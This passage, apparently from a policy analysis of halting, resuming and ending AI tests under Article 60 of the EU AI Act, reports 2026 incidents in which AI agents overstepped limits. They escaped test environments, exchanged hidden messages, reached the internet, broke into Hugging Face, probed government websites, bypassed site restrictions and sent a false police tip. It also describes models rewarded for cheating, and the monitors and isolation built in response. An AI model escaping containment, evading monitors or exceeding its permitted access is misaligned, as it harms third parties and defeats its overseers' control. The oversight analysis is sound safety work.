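On paper the AI Act is stricter about timing, because a developer that has not mitigated immediately gets no grace period. But the Act sets no date, so a regulator would have to argue about what "immediate" meant in each case. The larger difference, shown in the last row, is that under Article 60(7) the developer that suspended the test decides for itself whether the mitigation has taken place and can restart without asking anyone, unless an authority has stepped in.

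A test plan can combine the two approaches by setting a limit in hours and requiring outside approval to resume. For the triage trial, four hours from the first report of an unexpected death would be enough, since hiding the ratings takes about an hour.

### OpenAI's halts of 2026

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's most complete procedure for resuming a test. The model involved works alone for hours or days. During limited use by staff, it worked around restrictions in ways that existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access. The company built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session, not just single actions, and can pause it.

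Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. A replay is only partial evidence because, as OpenAI noted, the model does not always repeat the same action and engineers cannot perfectly reconstruct the original conditions. OpenAI restored only limited access, kept monitoring it, and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

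OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it found evidence that its own agents had been involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. The new safeguards had not been running in the evaluation that led to the break-in. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had left them off on purpose because the evaluation was meant to measure the models' hacking ability. The company had fixed the problem for one use of its models while a riskier use continued without the fix.

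The events before the break-in show the risk of restarting tests too early. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents crashed a shared service that supplied software to OpenAI's test environments. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the hacking evaluations resumed. The people leading the response did not know that agents in supposedly separate tests had been using the service to exchange messages and reach the internet, although another team had seen signs of both in late May.

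Anyone who had checked the repair for only one day would have concluded that it worked. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day. The agents succeeded shortly after midnight on 8 July, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

The rebuild also wiped the messages the agents had left for one another, which were probably the clearest sign of the real problem. OpenAI could reconstruct them later, but the people who approved the restart had the least complete information. They might have decided differently if they had asked other teams whether they had seen similar behaviour.

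The halt after the break-in was much broader. OpenAI stopped the evaluation on 19 July, after a security alert, and the next day blocked it from running at all. By 23 July it reported having shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the intrusion. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more copy, which had been little used. Even with the whole company mobilised, OpenAI took ten days from the first alert to find every copy. It has since begun building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by type of task or agent. It kept the models' files in restricted storage so investigators can still examine them.

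OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August. It gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety framework calls "Critical". In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research, training or products, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) likewise described a pause in "some aspects" of training.

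OpenAI let work resume one training run or set of tests at a time. Each had to meet new requirements for isolation from the internet and other systems, with the strictest requirements for Astra and anything related to hacking. Safety research moved to the new environments first. Training and evaluations that let the stronger models use tools also had to run under a monitor that reads the models' reasoning and actions, which OpenAI estimated would increase the computing needed for the monitored work by about 20%. On 26 August the largest planned training run was still on hold while OpenAI used smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour.

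The new monitoring came with a stopping rule. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the American rule for medical devices, under which a study continues until the sponsor determines that the risk is unreasonable. Stopping by default makes sense when agents can do damage in hours and a pause does little harm. It would also suit the triage tool, but not a device that keeps a patient alive.

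OpenAI paused training again in September, hours after disclosing that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The incidents did not appear to have exposed non-public information, so OpenAI halted over much less harm than in July. It said it would resume only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to pause again in future.

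That condition is hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI did not name a test the safeguards had to pass or an outside body that had to agree, and it does not appear to have published when it ended the pause or what evidence it relied on. It had at least listed its technical requirements for the August restart.

### Anthropic's halts of 2026

Anthropic's halt of its hacking evaluations in July also led to new conditions for resuming. While the tests were paused, Anthropic installed a system that detects a model trying to escape its environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also searched recent transcripts for earlier escapes and moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It asked outside evaluators to commit to a set of practices, including these:

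- running tests without internet access by default, and verifying this before each evaluation
- having the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test begins
- checking that each task has a solution, since agents facing an impossible task often look for other routes
- stating in the instructions what the model may and may not access

By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed both internal and external hacking evaluations. It had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, then restarted most of it but kept some training environments closed until someone had reviewed them by hand.

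It had not finished working out why the models behaved as they did. This was defensible, because the immediate cause was a misconfigured connection, and a model without internet access cannot attack anyone online, whatever its reasons. Analysis in September supported that view. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all the cases came from evaluations built by one outside partner, and that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet although the models had been told they were offline.

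But the halt covered only hacking evaluations, and the underlying behaviour was more widespread. On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude models had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including government sites, during ordinary web tasks. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a false tip that one model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic did not find it until 28 September. The police marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic considered the real-world impact of all these cases minimal.

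Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations but did not halt the evaluations as a whole. It moved some public evaluations offline and discontinued others. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the suspension will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. When Anthropic tested its new blocking tools, they stopped every reported case. That check is necessary, but the engineers presumably knew those cases when they built the tools, so the result is only weak evidence that the tools would stop behaviour nobody has seen yet.

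"Reliable" is as vague a condition as OpenAI's "confident". Anthropic had been more exact in the spring, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because faulty ones were rewarding models for cheating. It flagged over 10% of the environments and put each one back only after it was fixed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that staff moved to security work also had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs. Flawed environments still stayed in use because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

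### Conditions for resuming

The first requirement for resuming a test is evidence that the developer has fixed the cause. The fix must meet all six conditions for an adequate mitigation, because urgency is no longer an excuse once the test is suspended. Given OpenAI's experience in July, the developer should also ask every team and site whether they have seen the same behaviour before, and search the old logs for it, before anybody approves a restart. It should also list every other place where the system runs and confirm that the fix is there too.

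The developer then revises the testing plan. The US device rules offer a model, since they require a notice even for certain small changes that a sponsor can make without prior approval. For a change to the device, the notice must summarise the information that prompted it, refer to the relevant parts of the original plan, and state that a risk analysis found no new risks and that tests confirmed the new design. The triage developer could send a similar notice to the ethics committee and the market surveillance authority, along with its account of the harm. Article 60 does not clearly require this, but an authority should be told when a test it approved changes.

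People need to consent again if the risk has changed, or if what the developer told them is no longer true. The revised form for the triage trial should explain how many patients the tool underrated, what the developer changed and what the developer still does not know. In a longer trial, existing subjects should get the same information and a new chance to leave. If the investigation cleared the tool and the risk is as the original form described, a short notice is enough.

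Tests of AI agents may have no subjects to ask. The developer can instead notify the organisations that the agents could reach, or make sure the agents cannot reach any.

The test should then return in stages. The triage tool could begin with its ratings hidden from nurses until it has rated 120 patients who need an interpreter without a dangerous error, which takes about 24 days. Nurses could then see the ratings on day shifts only, with a senior nurse rechecking the low ones, before the tool returns to nights. Each stage needs a named person who decides whether to start the next one, and a minimum number of patients, because a stage defined only by dates can end without testing anything. The first stage should include the conditions that caused the failure, since two weeks of hidden daytime ratings without an error would be weak evidence that a tool that failed at night is now safe.

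Three weeks to find and correct the fault, followed by 24 days of hidden ratings, would take up a quarter of a six-month test. Article 60 does not specify whether the six-month limit keeps running during a suspension. If it does, the developer will probably need the extension.

Finally, a resumed trial should stop more readily than the original. The score that halted the trial is already at its limit of 2.7726, so the developer has to choose a new starting value. Restarting at zero would ignore the harm the tool has already done. Starting halfway to the limit, at 1.3863, is equivalent to counting one harm before the trial resumes. James Lucas and Ronald Crosier proposed this kind of head start in 1982 for monitoring factories, so that the alarm would sound quickly if someone had restarted a process without repairing it.

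With the head start, a second harm within the first 462 uses, or about nine days, would stop the trial again, whereas a new trial would normally allow two harms and stop at the third. The developer would need 980 uses without harm to accept the tool, up from 519. The chance of accepting a tool that causes harm at the intolerable rate falls from 20% to about 5%, but the chance of stopping a tool that is fine rises from about 3% to about 14%. That seems a reasonable trade-off after a real failure. If the investigation showed that the first stop was a false alarm, the score can start from zero.

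### What suspensions cost

The main objection to suspending tests readily is that developers learn less. OpenAI argued in July that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers have to learn from limited, closely watched use, which is how it found the faults in its long-running model. A developer that stops at every problem and restarts only when it is certain will learn slowly, and may launch a product it understands less well.

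A suspension can also take away benefits. Suppose the triage tool spots one heart attack per 1,000 patients that nurses alone would miss. If 1,050 patients arrive during a three-week suspension, nurses would miss about one heart attack that the tool would have caught. If the fault only causes three more people to wait in severe pain, many doctors would keep the tool running.

In the middle of a trial, the harms have been recorded but the benefit is usually still unproven, so the two are hard to compare. But the developer can keep collecting evidence while the trial is suspended. With the tool's ratings hidden from staff, it can count how many heart attacks the tool would have caught and how many patients it would have underrated. After a few weeks, the developer knows more about both the benefit and the harms, and the tool has put no patients at risk in that time. This problem is therefore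 much less serious for systems that only advise.

The objection is stronger against halting tests of AI agents, which cannot run with their outputs hidden. Pausing a hacking evaluation also stops the developer from learning how dangerous its model is, so if training and release go ahead anyway, the suspension makes the company less safe. A developer that halts such an evaluation should delay any decision that depends on the result, as OpenAI did with its largest training run, and use smaller or fully offline tests in the meantime.

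Resuming early has risks too, and the developer often underestimates them because it feels the delay every day but feels the next failure only if it happens. OpenAI's evaluations restarted within about two days of the July outage. After the break-in, the company lost far more time. It disabled the evaluation, paused training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest run at the end of August. Nobody can know whether a longer halt in early July would have uncovered the real problem, but the information needed to find it already existed inside the company.

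If every halt lasts three months, however, nurses and engineers will hesitate to report the events that trigger one. Short, narrow halts that staff regard as routine are more likely to happen on time. A plan can encourage such halts by scheduling early reviews, perhaps after two days and then weekly, at which the developer must justify both the continued halt and its scope.

A suspension needs a deadline. Without one, a developer can leave an embarrassing trial suspended indefinitely and never admit failure, tell the patients what went wrong or withdraw its software. If the plan ends the trial unless the developer meets the conditions for resuming within, say, 90 days, someone has to decide whether the trial resumes or ends.

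## Terminating a test and recalling the system

A developer that cannot meet the conditions for resuming by the deadline should end the test. During a suspension, the testing plan and its approval stay in place, and the hospitals keep the software in case staff need to switch it on again. Termination cancels the plan and its approval, and the developer takes the system back. To test again, the developer needs a new plan, a new approval and new consent.

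Article 60(7) of the AI Act requires a recall only when a test terminates, so developers have a reason to describe a stop as a suspension, which can let them leave their software on a hospital's computers. Article 60(8), in Osborne Clarke's copy, requires the developer to notify the regulator of both suspensions and terminations. But the only deadline for ending a suspension is the Act's overall limit on a test, which is six months, or a year with the extension, and it is unclear whether that limit keeps running while the test is halted. Some suspensions eventually become terminations, as when General Motors gave up on its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024, more than a year after Cruise had taken its driverless cars off the road.

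### Findings that justify ending a test

Some systems are safe only with a safeguard that defeats their purpose. Suppose nobody can predict which patients the triage tool will underrate, so a senior nurse has to recheck all 30 low ratings each day, which takes five hours. If the tool was meant to save nurses three hours a day, it now adds two hours of work. Without the recheck, patients get hurt. No version of the trial is both safe and useful, so the developer should end it.

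The developer does not need to know the cause to reach that conclusion. ACCORD, a large American diabetes trial, compared intensive control of blood sugar with a standard target. The trial stopped the intensive treatment after an average of 3.7 years because more patients in that group were dying, according to *Intensive glycemic control and kidney disease risk*, a later analysis of its data. Researchers still disagree about what caused the extra deaths. Sometimes ending one part of a trial is enough. In February 2026 the US National Institutes of Health ended one arm of a stroke trial, in which patients took low-dose Xarelto, a blood thinner, with aspirin. Fierce Pharma's *NIH stops Xarelto arm of stroke trial* reported that an independent board had found more safety events and little chance that the combination would work.

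A developer can also write this ground into the plan. *Stem cell treatment for regeneration of the rotator cuff*, the protocol for a Danish trial of shoulder surgery, ends the trial if half or more of the patients in either group have a major complication. Staff check after every five patients, and the protocol rules out changing the treatment during the trial. Half is a very high threshold, and the investigators still audit the cases before they decide, but the limit is in writing before the trial starts.

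A test should also end when it can no longer answer its research question, even if it has harmed nobody, because its subjects would be taking a risk for nothing. *VIVALDI-CT shaping care home COVID-19 testing policy* describes an English trial of regular COVID-19 testing for care-home staff that recruited 85 homes and began following the first of them in January 2023. The trial recruited fewer homes than planned and recorded far fewer outcome events than expected. In July its steering committee recommended stopping, and follow-up ended a month later.

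An AI test can also fail to answer its question if developers change the system during the test. Suppose nurses alone dangerously underrate 10 patients in 1,000, and the triage developer hopes to show that the tool halves that rate. If half of the 9,000 patients arrive on shifts with the tool and half on shifts without it, the trial has nearly an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If engineers replace the model halfway through, only the second half of the trial provides data on the new version, and the chance drops to about 50%. Article 60 limits a test to the time it needs to achieve its objectives. A regulator could reasonably argue that a test with no prospect of achieving them has already lasted too long.

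Repeated failure after fixes is harder to judge, since any single fix can fail by bad luck. Suppose a team that understands a fault repairs it 70% of the time, a team that does not repairs it 10% of the time, and the hospital starts out 80% sure that the developer understands the fault. The first fix then has a 58% chance of working. For the next fix, the chance falls to 44% after one failure and 28% after two. These figures are invented, but the chance would fall with any sensible figures, because each failure is evidence that the developer does not understand its own system. A plan can therefore end the test when the same harm returns after a second fix, unless someone independent finds that the cause was different.

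Finally, a test loses its basis if it no longer has the consent or permission it depends on. This happens when an ethics committee or hospital withdraws, or when a regulator cancels its approval. Consent can also be missing without anyone withdrawing it. If the consent form said that a nurse checks every rating, but the log shows that nobody did on busy nights, those patients did not consent to the trial that was run. The developer can correct the form for new patients, but it still has no valid consent from the earlier ones.

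### Clinical trials of AI systems

There seems to be no published case of a clinical trial that ended early because an AI system harmed patients. The nearest evidence comes from *Trial Factors Associated With Completion of Clinical Trials Evaluating AI* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which reports a December 2023 search of ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest trial registry. The search found 536 finished or abandoned trials with an AI system as the main intervention. Of these, 51 had been suspended, terminated or withdrawn: 22 for administrative reasons such as logistics or funding, 13 for lack of participants, 3 for poor interim results and 12 for other reasons. Harm was not a separate category, though a few cases may be counted under "other" or "poor results".

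Cancer trials give a rough comparison. *Early Termination of Oncology Clinical Trials in the United States* counted 1,975 that ended early, 4.6% of them because of toxicity. If the 51 AI trials had stopped for harm at the same rate, about two would have done so, and the chance of finding none would be roughly 9%. The gap is therefore only suggestive, especially since testing a triage tool is much less risky than testing chemotherapy. Most of the AI systems in the registry were also meant for doctors and nurses, who can catch a bad recommendation before it reaches the patient.

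The more worrying explanation is that these trials do not look for harm from the AI. Faults do turn up later. Novyny.LIVE's *AI in medicine is harming people*, which summarises a Reuters report, mentions 182 recalls linked to 60 AI devices with American approval. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of approval.

Some newer trials are better equipped to notice AI errors. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications*, a protocol for a trial in patients who have had heart surgery, counts it as an error if the chatbot raises no alert in the 48 hours before a serious complication, or if it repeatedly raises alarms about healthy patients. An independent board reviews the errors when the trial has enrolled 25%, 50% and 75% of its patients.

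### Uber after the crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set it not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator was looking at her phone, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

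Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day, in Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto as well as Tempe, according to Korosec (2018) in *Uber Halts All Self-Driving Car Testing After Fatal Accident*. This was the right scope because the faults were not specific to Tempe. The previous autumn the company had cut the crew of its test cars from two operators to one, partly to run more cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it had also caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy.

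Arizona's governor ordered Uber to suspend testing on 26 March. Uber had already parked its cars, but the order meant it could no longer decide alone when to resume. On 23 May the company permanently ended its Arizona testing, regardless of what the federal inquiry might find, as Fortune's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018) reported. It laid off 300 workers there, and CNN (2018) noted that most of them had supervised the cars.

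Closing the Arizona site removed the danger only in Arizona. Uber said it wanted to test near its engineers in Pittsburgh. The city's mayor, who learned of the plan from social media, objected. He wanted the cars kept off the streets until the federal investigation ended, and limited to 25 mph after that.

Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018, eleven months before the NTSB adopted its report, on a one-mile loop near its offices with a 25 mph speed limit. At that speed a car has about 31% of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph, the top speed in Uber's earlier tests. Associated Press' *Uber resumes autonomous vehicle tests in Pittsburgh* (2018) reported that Uber also limited testing to a few cars, on weekdays, in daylight and decent weather. Pennsylvania required only one backup driver below 25 mph, according to CBS News' *Uber To Resume Autonomous Vehicle Testing In Pittsburgh*, but Uber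 put two people in each car.

Uber resumed testing before the final report, but it had talked to the investigators and acted on much of what they found. The software now braked in an emergency even if it could only reduce the force of the impact, and it allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had previously switched off during automated driving, stayed on, and a camera tracked the driver's eyes. When Uber replayed the Tempe crash in simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the collision, though the engineers had had months to study that crash. Uber told the NTSB in 2019 that its new safety management system would take four to five years to put fully in place, so the cars returned well before that work was finished.

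Uber ended testing in Arizona and suspended it at its other sites. That was defensible, because Arizona had barred its cars indefinitely, whereas Pennsylvania's transport department cleared them to return that December. But a company can make closing one site look like the end of a dangerous programme while it prepares to test the same cars elsewhere. A developer that ends a test at one hospital should tell the other hospitals testing the system whether the reason was specific to that site.

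### Preparing a recall

The AI Act defines a recall as any measure that aims to get a system returned to the developer, taken out of service or disabled after deployers have received it. Because the measure only has to aim at this result, an email asking hospitals to uninstall a system might qualify. The definition also refers to deployers, which leaves out people who use a system privately. If a company gives heart monitors directly to volunteers, the definition does not clearly cover taking them back.

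Article 60(7) requires a procedure for "prompt" recall but attaches no number to the word. The triage developer should have its procedure ready before the first patient arrives, with at least:

- a list of every copy, including backups and demonstration machines, and a person to call about each
- a way to disable each copy, preferably without its holder's help
- a time limit, such as one hour to switch the tool off and two days to remove it
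- a check that each copy has really gone

A rehearsal will show which parts of the recall plan would not work in practice. For example, a developer that rehearses on a Sunday evening may find that two hospitals answer within ten minutes but the third has nobody on duty who can log in to the server.

Software that runs on the developer's own computers is the easiest to recall, because the developer can cut off access for everyone at once. Installed copies are harder to recall. The hospital may keep one on a laptop for use when the network fails, and its backup system may restore the tool months later. OpenAI needed ten days in July 2026 to find every copy of a model inside its own company. The developer can make each copy stop working unless a key is renewed every week, so that any copy the recall misses expires. But a forgotten renewal could switch the tool off in the middle of a shift, so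 this precaution is safe only if the nurses can still work without the tool.

A physical product must be recalled or made safe where it is. Switching it off remotely may not be enough. For example, a home heart monitor that has been switched off looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong, so patients may keep relying on it until someone tells them it is off and collects it. Surgery to remove an implant may be riskier than leaving it in place, so the patient and their doctor should decide whether to remove it.

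An AI system is hardest to recall once others have its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can copy them perfectly, run them offline and build new models from them. A developer that shared them with ten named hospitals under contract can demand deletion and check some of the computers, but one that published them can do little more than ask websites to remove the files and warn people. Such a request might still meet the Act's definition of a recall, since it aims to end the system's use, but it would protect hardly anyone. A developer that has to be able to recall a system should keep the weights to itself during the test and let others use the model through its servers.

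### How Tay came back

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter in March 2016. Users quickly taught it to deny the Holocaust and abuse women, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. It returned a week later, on 30 March. According to Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, it tweeted several times a second that people were too fast and should take a rest, flooding the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft then made the account private.

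Microsoft said that it had reactivated Tay inadvertently during testing, according to a statement quoted in NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter*. The model that engineers were repairing could therefore still post to the public account. Switching off the chatbot had stopped the harm, but one mistake was enough to start it again. Revoking the account's credentials would have prevented the model from posting, and engineers do not need a live account to test a fix.

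The spamming chatbot didn't badly hurt anyone, but the same mistake with the triage tool would be worse, because a rating that reappeared on the nurses' screens would look as if the tool had officially returned. After a recall, the developer should remove both the tool and its connection to the hospital's patient records, then have someone try to use the tool the next day.

### Decisions that outlive the test

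The tool's past decisions remain in force after it is switched off. A low rating may still be in a patient's medical record, or may have put someone on a list for an appointment in three months' time. Few patients will know that they have anything to reverse, so after a termination for harm the hospital should review all of these decisions without waiting for requests. It should start with those where a delay could injure someone. The developer also has to keep answering messages sent to its contact address, even if it has disbanded the project team.

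Some harm appears only after the test has ended. Clinical trials usually keep following patients who have stopped the treatment. When the ACCORD trial stopped its intensive treatment, doctors moved the patients receiving it to the standard treatment and kept tracking their health. Article 60 does not mention follow-up.

Suppose the developer ends the triage trial after three months, when about 2,700 patients have had a low rating. Calling each of them for ten minutes would take 450 hours, or about twelve weeks of one nurse's time. To shorten the list, the hospital can first search its records and remove patients whom a doctor has since examined and cleared. That search misses anyone who went to a different hospital or died at home, so the hospital should also check the death register.

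How long follow-up should last depends on the illness. A missed heart attack usually becomes apparent within days, but a missed cancer could take a year. Before the test, the developer should set this period and ask patients for permission to contact them later, even if they withdraw. It should also set aside the money for this at the start, because a company whose only product has failed may not exist a year later.

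### Keeping and deleting personal data

Follow-up depends on records that data-protection law would otherwise require developers to delete. Article 60 requires deletion of personal data when a subject withdraws and asks for it, and after police tests conducted without consent, but it has no general rule requiring deletion when a test ends.

The police rule assumes that the test does its subjects no harm. If the system did harm someone, deleting the data could destroy the proof, and that person may never have known about the test. The police should look for harm before they delete anything and show the regulator what they find.

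Regulatory sandboxes have a similar gap. Under Article 59, a developer that reuses personal data collected for another purpose must delete the data on leaving the sandbox or when the retention period ends. It has to keep logs of the processing only while it takes part, unless another law sets a different period. The description of how it trained and tested the system remains, along with the results, but an investigator could not trace an error back to a particular person.

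For the triage trial, a practical approach is to split the records between the hospital and the developer. The hospital keeps the names and telephone numbers, which it needs for ordinary care anyway. The developer keeps the ratings and inputs under code numbers and deletes them on a date set in the plan, after follow-up and any legal claims are over. If engineers used patients' data to update the model, traces of it may remain in the weights even after the records are deleted. This is another reason to lock the recalled model away until the investigation ends and then destroy it.

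### Reporting the final outcomes

Article 60(8) also requires the developer to notify the regulator of the test's "final outcomes". It sets no deadline and does not explain what the outcomes should include. A developer could comply with one sentence saying that the test ended in May and the hospitals have removed the software.

A single final report works poorly when harm takes months to appear. A report written in the week of the recall would leave out patients whose illness nobody had found yet, and one written a year later would come too late for other hospitals that might be about to try a similar tool. The triage developer can send two reports instead. The first, sent within days, would cover the harms so far, the suspected cause and any copies of the system it has been unable to disable. The second, sent at the end of the follow-up period, would give the full count of harms, and patients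 should get a version they can understand.

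## Who can order a test to stop

A nurse will probably be the first to see the triage tool make a dangerous mistake. The nurse can ignore the rating but does not know whether the tool is making the same mistake at other hospitals. The developer can check the logs from every hospital but may not learn until the next day that the patient got worse. The regulator can stop the trial across the whole country but will usually hear last. The speeds below are rough estimates for the triage trial.

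| Who | What they see | What they can stop | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | One patient and one rating | Her own use of the rating, or the whole department's if the plan allows it | Seconds to minutes |
| Hospital managers | What happened to patients at their site | The tool at their site | About an hour |
| Patient | Their own care | Use of the tool on them | Minutes, if they know about it |
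| Developer's safety staff | Logs from every site, but few patient outcomes | Every copy the developer controls | Minutes, if someone is on call |
| Developer's executives | Summaries, costs and deadlines | The whole programme | Hours to days |
| Independent committee | Results for patients with and without the tool | Nothing directly, because it advises | Days to months |
| Regulator | The developer's reports and whatever an inspection finds | The test in its own country | Days to weeks |

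### At the hospital

Article 60 of the AI Act requires overseers to have the authority to do their job, but it does not specify whether that authority covers one patient's rating or the whole tool. The triage plan can let the senior nurse on duty hide all ratings for the rest of her shift without asking anyone. An unnecessary halt would affect only about 17 patients. Toyota's assembly workers have long had a similar power. Any worker who spots a fault can pull a cord, and the line stops unless a team leader resolves the problem in time. Nurses will not use such a power if they expect a reprimand, so the hospital should wait until after the shift to ask for their reasons.

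But the nurse should not be the only safeguard. Uber relied on the operator of its test car in Tempe to intervene, but she was looking at her phone.

Hospital managers can switch the tool off at their own site, but they may hesitate if they have promised the developer six months of data. The hospital's written agreement with the developer should let either of them halt the test immediately without owing the other anything.

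A patient can withdraw from the test but cannot order it to stop. Under Article 60(5), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, a legally designated representative can also withdraw a subject, and withdrawal does not affect what the developer has already done. In an emergency department, this right is useful only if a nurse can immediately rate the patient without the tool. Several withdrawals close together are a warning. If 1 patient in 200 normally withdraws and five withdraw in one weekend, someone should find out why.

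Bystanders, such as a pedestrian or a company whose servers an AI agent has entered, cannot withdraw from a test because they never enrolled in it. They can only complain to the developer, the police or the regulator.

### Advisers and executives in AI companies

The developer's safety staff can usually stop a test fastest because they have access to every copy of the system. But they need the authority to do so without first convincing an executive, who may be asleep or may be swayed by the cost of a halt.

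The safety frameworks that AI companies publish mostly let advisers recommend and executives decide. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. Anthropic's 2025 policy had its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide jointly. Before going ahead, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors.

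These procedures mainly concern whether to train or release a model, and are much vaguer about who can halt a test that is already running. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers to an incident plan with procedures for judging severity and notifying internal teams, and to response teams that contain incidents, but it does not name anyone who can order a halt. Whether a model has crossed a risk threshold also depends partly on "holistic judgment", so the company's leaders have some room to decide that it has not.

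After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI adopted a 30-minute rule for severe alerts. The rule gives staff more power than the published framework does, because they don't have to persuade an executive first.

Executives answer for the whole company, while an adviser who holds a veto but has no responsibility for the product has little reason to approve anything. These are fair reasons to let executives decide whether to release a model or restart a test, where a few days' delay does little harm. They are poor reasons to make a safety engineer wait for a meeting while a faulty system keeps running.

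### Data monitoring committees in clinical trials

Sponsors of clinical trials have the same conflict of interest, and since the 1960s many have handed the accumulating results to a data monitoring committee. Each committee usually has three to seven members, including doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician. Some also include an ethicist or a patient representative. Members should not work for the sponsor, treat patients in the trial or gain financially from its result, although the sponsor normally pays their fees.

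Before the trial begins, the members agree on a charter. It sets out how often they meet, how many must be present, what data they see, which stopping boundaries they use and who receives their advice.

In a blinded trial, patients and their doctors do not know who is getting the treatment, and the sponsor sees only pooled results. The committee sees each group's results in a confidential report from a statistician outside the trial team. The sponsor's staff can join an open session on recruitment and data quality, but they leave before the committee compares the groups in a closed session.

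A trial of the weight-loss drug Contrave showed why sponsors should not see or publish interim results. In 2015 its maker, Orexigen, disclosed results based on a quarter of the heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths that the trial was designed to count. These events appeared to be 41% less frequent with the drug. Once half of the events had occurred, the reduction was only 12%, which could easily have been chance. The trial ended early because the disclosure had compromised it.

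The committee can recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial, and the sponsor then decides. There seems to be no reliable count of how often sponsors reject this advice, partly because committees keep their minutes confidential. The best-known cases suggest that sponsors take warnings about deaths seriously. On 2 December 2006 Pfizer ended a trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, after the trial's committee found 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug, and its chief executive had praised it to investors two days earlier.

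Committees also have influence because they can report concerns to outsiders. In March 2021 the committee overseeing the American trial of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine told the company and US health officials that the company's newly announced results might be out of date. The officials published the concern within a day, and that week AstraZeneca lowered its estimate of the vaccine's efficacy from 79% to 76%.

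A committee has less power to keep a trial going than to stop one. The sponsor of CONVINCE, a blood-pressure drug trial with more than 16,000 patients, ended it two years early for commercial reasons. This made the trial less able to answer its question, after patients had already taken the risks of participating.

### What a committee for AI tests would need

Article 60 does not require a committee. American drug and device rules require one only for emergency research on patients who cannot consent. Sponsors of other trials set one up by choice or because a funder requires it.

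The usual committee would be too slow for software. If the triage committee met every three months, it would first see results after about 4,500 patients. If the tool caused harm at the intolerable rate of 4 in 1,000, about 18 of those patients would have waited in severe pain. The stopping boundary would halt such a trial after about 18 days on average. The trial should therefore halt as soon as it crosses the boundary, before the committee reviews it. Two committee members on call would review the halt within a day, and the full committee would then decide whether the trial can resume.

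The committee would also need an engineer who can read the system's logs, because doctors and statisticians cannot easily challenge a developer's account of a software fault. The committee should see a list of every change to the tool. Unlike a pill in a drug trial, the triage tool may be updated several times during the test, and a fall in harms means little if nobody knows which version the patients got. The hospital should send patient outcomes straight to the committee so that the developer cannot choose what to include.

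Keeping results from the developer is harder than in a drug trial, because engineers need to study failures to fix them. The committee could give the engineers the individual cases but keep the running totals to itself, which would also hide the totals from whoever classifies the harms.

Tests of AI agents often have no comparison group and no patients, so a committee overseeing them would mostly judge whether the system can escape its environment and what it has done outside it. The committee would need security experts, and some of what they saw would be too dangerous to publish. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute might supply members used to handling such information.

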